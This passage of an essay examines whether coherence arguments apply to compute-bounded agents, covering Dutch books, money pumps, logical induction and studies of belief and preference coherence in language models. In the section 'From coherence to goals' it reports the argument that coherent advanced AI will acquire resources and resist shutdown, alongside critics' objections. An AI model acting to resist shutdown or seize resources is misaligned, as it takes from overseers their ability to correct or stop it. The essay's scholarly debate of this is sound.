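The result also covers only single bets. An agent with the best feasible predictions for each step may still fail at longer tasks, just as the best efficient next-token predictor can fail an efficient test on a longer passage.

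### Tractable environments

One reply is that most of the world isn't encrypted, so an agent that can't predict a cipher may still have an accurate model of doors, traffic and the weather over the next hour. The proof by Richens and colleagues supports this, because it recovers one transition at a time and needs the agent to succeed only at a small set of goals about that transition. Failure on ciphertext therefore doesn't prevent us from recovering a model of traffic. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise holds that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

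The reply is convincing for the parts of an environment where an agent demonstrably does well on long goals, but it is weaker as a forecast of what training will produce. Even if an environment follows a simple law that a small program could use, a network may learn a richer model than the law itself, as did the transformers that had to predict cellular automata without simulating every step. Or it may learn rules of thumb that work only on familiar tasks.

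In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such rules of thumb. They trained a transformer on sequences of 1,000 observations of the positions of simulated planets orbiting a sun. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit the predicted forces, the result did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

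This failure may arise partly because a light planet's path hardly depends on its mass, while the force on it is proportional to its mass. A summary of the past that suffices to predict positions can therefore leave out much of what determines the force. This doesn't explain why the network's formula varied from one sample to another. That variation suggests the network had no single law to apply.

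Vafa and colleagues also tested how networks trained on the board game Othello generalise. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled sequences, and looked at how it labelled others. They repeated this many times with new labels. A network that generalises by position should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same position, and often different labels to sequences that don't. The networks had only a weak tendency to do this. They seemed to group positions by which moves were legal next.

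These findings are compatible with the theorems. Two Othello positions with the same legal moves can lead to different games, so an optimal predictor must store information that distinguishes them, but it doesn't have to use that information when it learns a new task. Richens and colleagues similarly note that their result proves that an agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. The difference between storing and using this information matters in practice, because the networks that generalised more by the true state also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on that state.

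## Whether coherence theorems hold for compute-bounded agents

Coherence arguments are meant to show what an agent must be like if nobody can exploit it. According to some, its degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. According to others, its choices must maximise the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. The arguments about belief assume an agent with unlimited computation, because it would have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

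### Sure losses and money pumps

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1, so the forecaster loses 10 cents whatever the weather. This set of bets is a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to defend standard probability theory. An agent that bets at its own odds is open to a sure loss if and only if its degrees of belief break a law of probability. A related argument concludes that the agent must also update its beliefs by conditioning on what it learns.

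The counterpart for preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a cent to swap its drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, it swaps to cocoa, then coffee, then back to tea, and ends up with its original drink and 3 cents less.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 concerns preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

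- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$, and $Y$ is at least as good as $Z$, then $X$ is at least as good as $Z$.
- Independence: if $X$ is better than $Y$, then $pX+(1-p)Z$ is better than $pY+(1-p)Z$ for every $Z$ and every $p$ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $X$ is better than $Y$ and $Y$ is better than $Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other mixture is worse.

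An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Money-pump arguments try to justify the axioms by showing that agents who violate them can be exploited. These arguments are separate from the theorem, which doesn't involve exploitation, and they need further assumptions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that even the most careful set of these arguments, which Johan Gustafsson published in 2022, assumes completeness when arguing for the other three axioms.

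### A published hash

If $A$ implies $B$, the laws of probability require $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfectly coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

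A hash example shows why a feasible agent shouldn't try to meet the requirement. Someone picks a random 128-bit secret and publishes its 256-bit hash. Almost certainly only one 128-bit string has that hash, so the hash and the hash function together determine the secret's first bit. A logically omniscient agent would give probability 0 or 1 to the statement that this bit is 1. A feasible agent can't find the secret, so it should give probability 1/2, as Kosoy's optimal estimators do for questions of this kind. Its expected squared error would then be 0.25. If it picked 0 or 1 arbitrarily, its expected squared error would be 0.5, and its log loss would be infinite half the time.

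The agent is technically open to a Dutch book. If the bit is 1, it follows logically that anyone who buys the ticket from the agent for 50 cents will profit. But a bettor has to know which side to take, which requires either knowing the secret or searching through up to $2^{128}$ strings. The agent is no worse off than someone who bets on a coin that another person has already looked at.

Other inconsistencies are easy to find. If the agent gave probability 0.5 to the bit being 1 and 0.6 to it being 0, any bettor could exploit the agent without knowing anything about the secret.

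### Requiring only known implications

One response is to relax the laws of probability until the agent has worked out how statements are related. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. On Hacking's view, an agent has to respect a logical implication only once the agent knows about it. The agent can then assign a probability of 1/2 to each value of the hashed bit, because both are still possible as far as it knows.

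This is too permissive as a guide to what the agent should believe. An agent that gave 99% to "the first bit is 1" for every new hash would break no rule it knew of, but it would pay 99 cents for tickets worth 50 cents on average. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals leave open how to assign probabilities before a proof arrives.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

"Logical Induction" keeps the idea of exploitation but limits the exploiter's computing time. An agent's probabilities are treated as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, and prices change from day to day as a slow process proves more theorems. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day, in time polynomial in the number of days so far. It exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not,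 across all assignments of truth values allowed by the theorems proved so far. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, by the following construction:

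1. List all efficient traders, and let trader $k$ start on day $k$.
2. For each whole number $b$, make a copy of each trader and scale down its trades so that it can never lose more than $b$ dollars.
3. Combine all the copies into one firm, giving each copy the weight $2^{-k-b}$. The firm as a whole can then lose at most $2.
4. On day $n$, search for prices at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. Its total gain stays below $1.

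If a trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, but step 4 prevents the firm from doing so. Suitable prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Suppose the firm trades in one statement. If it would buy at $0 and sell at $1, it would do neither at some price in between. If it would buy even at $1, a price of $1 leaves it no profit. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements.

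Continuity also resolves the paradox posed by a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or more, no price would be stable.

Many properties follow from the fact that the inductor can't be exploited. The price of every statement converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The inductor learns to give a probability close to 1 to "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" by day $n$, even if running the program on $n$ would take far longer. It also learns to give the three separate outputs probabilities that add up to nearly 1. If no test that can use the market's prices finds a pattern in which statements in a series are true, the inductor gives each statement a probability roughly equal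 to the fraction that are true. For example, it gives a probability of about 10% that a digit extremely far into π is a 7, provided those digits are hard to predict.

By the same reasoning, an inductor should learn to assign a probability of about 1/2 to each bit in an endless series of hashed bits. But the bits must be hard to predict for the inductor as well as for the traders, and the inductor uses much more computation than they do. Step 4 is a brute-force search that checks every assignment of truth values to the statements being traded. Logical induction therefore shows that beliefs can be safe from efficient exploiters, but not that an efficient agent can have such beliefs.

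### The lack of guarantees at finite times

The criterion allows very large losses as long as they are finite. Under the weights in the construction, a copy of trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars can gain up to $3\times2^{k+b}$ dollars. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, that is about $7.6\times10^{30}$. A logical inductor also still satisfies the criterion after any changes to its prices on a finite number of days, so the criterion doesn't constrain its prices in the first billion days.

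There is also no general way to calculate how long a provable statement's price will take to approach $1. Suppose a program could take any statement and any threshold below $1, and give a day after which the price would stay above the threshold if the statement were provable. We could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that was below a threshold after the day given for it. One search would always succeed, because a provable statement has a proof and an unprovable statement's price converges to less than $1. But no program can decide provability for every statement, so such a program can't exist.

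The guarantees are therefore weak for a single hash. The inductor's initial price for the first bit can be anything, and the price eventually goes to 0 or 1 once the slow process has in effect tried the possible secrets. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and suggest trying a small set of constant-time and linear-time traders in a limited domain, with gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. They leave open whether this would work.

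### Paying for computation

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass took a different approach, in which computation reduces the agent's utility. In an example from *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011), an agent can either say whether a number is prime or pass and receive $1. Suppose that a correct answer pays $2, a wrong answer costs $20, and the agent quickly estimates a 25% chance that the number is prime. Guessing "not prime" has an expected value of $-\$3.50$. If working out the answer costs $5, the agent should pass.

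In ordinary decision theory, mathematical facts have no value because the agent is assumed to know them all. Here the agent should pay up to $1 to be told whether the number is prime. Halpern and Pass define the value of computational information to measure what learning such a fact is worth, and extend it to conversations with someone better informed.

Some standard results fail when computation lowers an agent's payoff. One is John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock paper scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Suppose randomising lowers a player's payoff even slightly. Against any given opponent, always making the best single move does at least as well as randomising and avoids this reduction, so both players would have to make fixed moves in an equilibrium.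 But then at least one of them could do better by switching to the move that beats the other's, so no equilibrium exists.

The approach faces the same regress that led Russell and Subramanian to bounded optimality. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) assumes that agents know what computational resources each program uses, and acknowledges that calculating the relevant probabilities may itself require substantial computation.

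### Inconsistencies that are too expensive to repair

A bounded-optimal agent may also keep rules that contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster uses two quick rules, and one gives a 20% chance of rain while the other gives a 25% chance of rain with wind. Rain with wind can't be more likely than rain. Setting both probabilities to 22.5% would reduce the total squared error by at least 0.00125 whatever the weather. But to make the correction, the forecaster has to run both rules even when someone asks about only one event, and the gain in accuracy may not justify the extra computation.

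Larger sets of rules are harder to check for contradictions. A thousand rules form 499,500 pairs, and a contradiction may involve many rules at once. Deciding whether a set of true/false rules is consistent is the satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient algorithm.

The usual reply is that forecasters are under pressure to remove inconsistencies that others can exploit. A bettor could buy a ticket on rain from the forecaster for 20 cents, sell it a ticket on rain with wind for 25 cents, and keep at least 5 cents. A million such trades would cost the forecaster at least $50,000, which is probably more than it would cost to fix the inconsistency. Training applies similar pressure, since a frequent inconsistency raises the training loss.

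The reply is convincing only for inconsistencies that are easy to find and do significant harm if they remain. Someone who doesn't know the secret can't exploit the forecaster's probability of 1/2 for a hashed bit, so the forecaster has no incentive to move it towards 0 or 1. An inconsistency that comes up once in a billion questions may never be worth repairing.

### From coherence to goals

Some AI safety researchers have used coherence arguments to predict that advanced AI will pursue goals, perhaps to the point of acquiring resources and resisting shutdown. Critics dispute this inference even for agents with unlimited computation.

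AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes Rohin Shah's objection that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. Whatever an agent does, some utility function gives its actual history a higher value than any other. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a utility function that rewards twitching. So if "goal-directed" excludes any behaviour, coherence doesn't imply goal-directedness. The same reasoning answers the money-pump argument, because an agent might prefer histories in which it trades in circles.

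*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disputes Shah's conclusion. If an agent cares about outcomes at all, it loses some of what it wants whenever its choices conflict, so it has a reason to remove the conflict. Developers also often train AI systems on the outcomes they achieve, and a system whose choices go in a cycle scores badly. These are good reasons to expect some goal-directedness, but they assume that the agent cares about outcomes, which no coherence theorem shows. The pressure to remove conflicts is also weaker for a bounded agent when it would lose more by searching for a conflict than by keeping it.

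Thornley's objection concerns completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. An indifferent person would then prefer the egg. This person has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which no utility function can represent.

The money pump for completeness exploits such a gap. Let $A$ be the egg with a dollar, $A^-$ the egg alone and $B$ the album. The agent may swap $A$ for $B$ and then $B$ for $A^-$, ending up with something worse than it had. But its preferences never require it to make both swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. The second claim assumes that its strict preferences are transitive,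 that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it reasons backwards from the end.

Critics reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. A looser definition would include any result that derives some form of consistency from avoiding some kind of loss. This dispute is mostly about words, and loosening the definition doesn't provide an argument for completeness.

A limit on computation affects the two halves of the policy differently. Remembering rejected options takes little computation, so a bounded agent can avoid ending up with $A^-$. Reasoning backwards can be infeasible, since 40 two-way choices in a row have about a trillion possible endings. An agent that can't reason backwards may find that its policy rules out the option it now prefers.

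### Tests of belief in language models

A language model's probabilities for strings of tokens are coherent by construction, because its next-token predictions define a single distribution over texts. Apart from rounding errors, nobody can make a Dutch book against it with bets on which tokens come next. Its probabilities can be inconsistent only when we consider what the tokens mean. For example, a model might give a 70% chance of "yes" to a question and a 60% chance of "yes" to its opposite, because the two questions are different strings.

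Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a form of consistency that depends on meaning. If the order of some observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian's predictions must satisfy

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})$$

for every $k$. With the coin whose bias is either 80% or 20%, for example, the probability of heads after one head is 0.68. If the predictor then imagines another toss, its probability rises to 0.765 after heads and falls to 0.5 after tails, and the average is $0.68\times0.765+0.32\times0.5=0.68$ again. A model that changes its average prediction after generating its own data has learned something from nothing.

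The researchers gave six models a list of observations, let each continue the list many times, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian model:

| Data | Observations given | Observations generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly consistent, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
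| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

In a further test on coin tosses, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the prompt isn't Bayesian. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) draws on their results to argue that language models only appear to reason probabilistically, but accepts that transformers can learn to be Bayesian in suitable training environments.

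That conclusion is too strong for the longer sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Because of this problem, Falck and colleagues rely mainly on shorter sequences and remove outliers. The test also assumes that the model should treat the order of the data as irrelevant. A Bayesian who had learned from internet text would give some weight to lists that drift or alternate, because people write such lists, and would fail the test without being incoherent. The experiments still show that these models, all from 2024 or earlier, didn't behave like a statistician who knows that the tosses are independent.

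*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) studies why transformers often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order. An exact Bayesian would never do this when the order carries no information. The paper traces the effect to positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer where each token is. It also reports that the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to raw frequencies, especially with few examples. After three heads in three tosses, the raw frequency gives heads a probability of 100%, while a common Bayesian rule gives 87.5%. Averaging a model's probabilities over many orderings removes the dependence on order, and the log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the individual orderings. But each ordering needs a separate run, so this is another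 inconsistency that takes extra computation to repair.

### Tests of preference in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the choices. They reported that more capable models had more coherent preferences. If the trend continued, it would support the view that scaling pushes networks towards expected-utility maximisation.

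Later studies also found that one ranking can fit a fixed set of choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four subjects, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fit. But the study also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, so a model may not act on a ranking that predicts its answers to survey questions.

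*Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that coherent values should extend to new cases, and varied the statements systematically to test this. Models were less coherent than the earlier work suggested, and size didn't reliably help:

| Model | Coherence without written reasoning | Coherence with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest | – | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
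| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised the coherence of both larger models by 17 to 20 points, and the smallest model with reasoning was more coherent than both larger ones without it. For these models, computation per answer mattered more than network size. We would expect this if some inconsistencies remain because no computation was used to check for them, although three models from one family are weak evidence.

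The remaining inconsistencies may not all be noise. If a model's choices came from one ranking plus random errors of the usual kind, they would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so a model that picks $A$ over $B$ 70% of the time and $B$ over $C$ 60% of the time would pick $A$ over $C$ at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations too large for such noise to explain, for example when gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, chose between victims in moral dilemmas. It proposes that models have several rankings.

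*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) found little sign of that. It tested each model on 12 sets of moral dilemmas that differed in severity and order of presentation. No model's choices were transitive in all 12 sets. In the sets where a model's choices were transitive, a single ranking usually explained them. No model fitted a mixture of rankings in most of its sets. The two studies used different dilemmas and statistical tests, so it isn't clear which explanation is right. Both are evidence against the idea that all of a model's choices come from one stable utility function plus noise.

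Financial choices looked more orderly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between investment portfolios against six axioms, including completeness, transitivity and continuity, and found that the models mostly satisfied them. Most models scored nearly perfectly on completeness, though some of those still didn't treat identical portfolios alike. These scores don't refute Thornley's objection, because a model forced to choose will pick something whether it is indifferent or has a preferential gap. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then reliably chose it.
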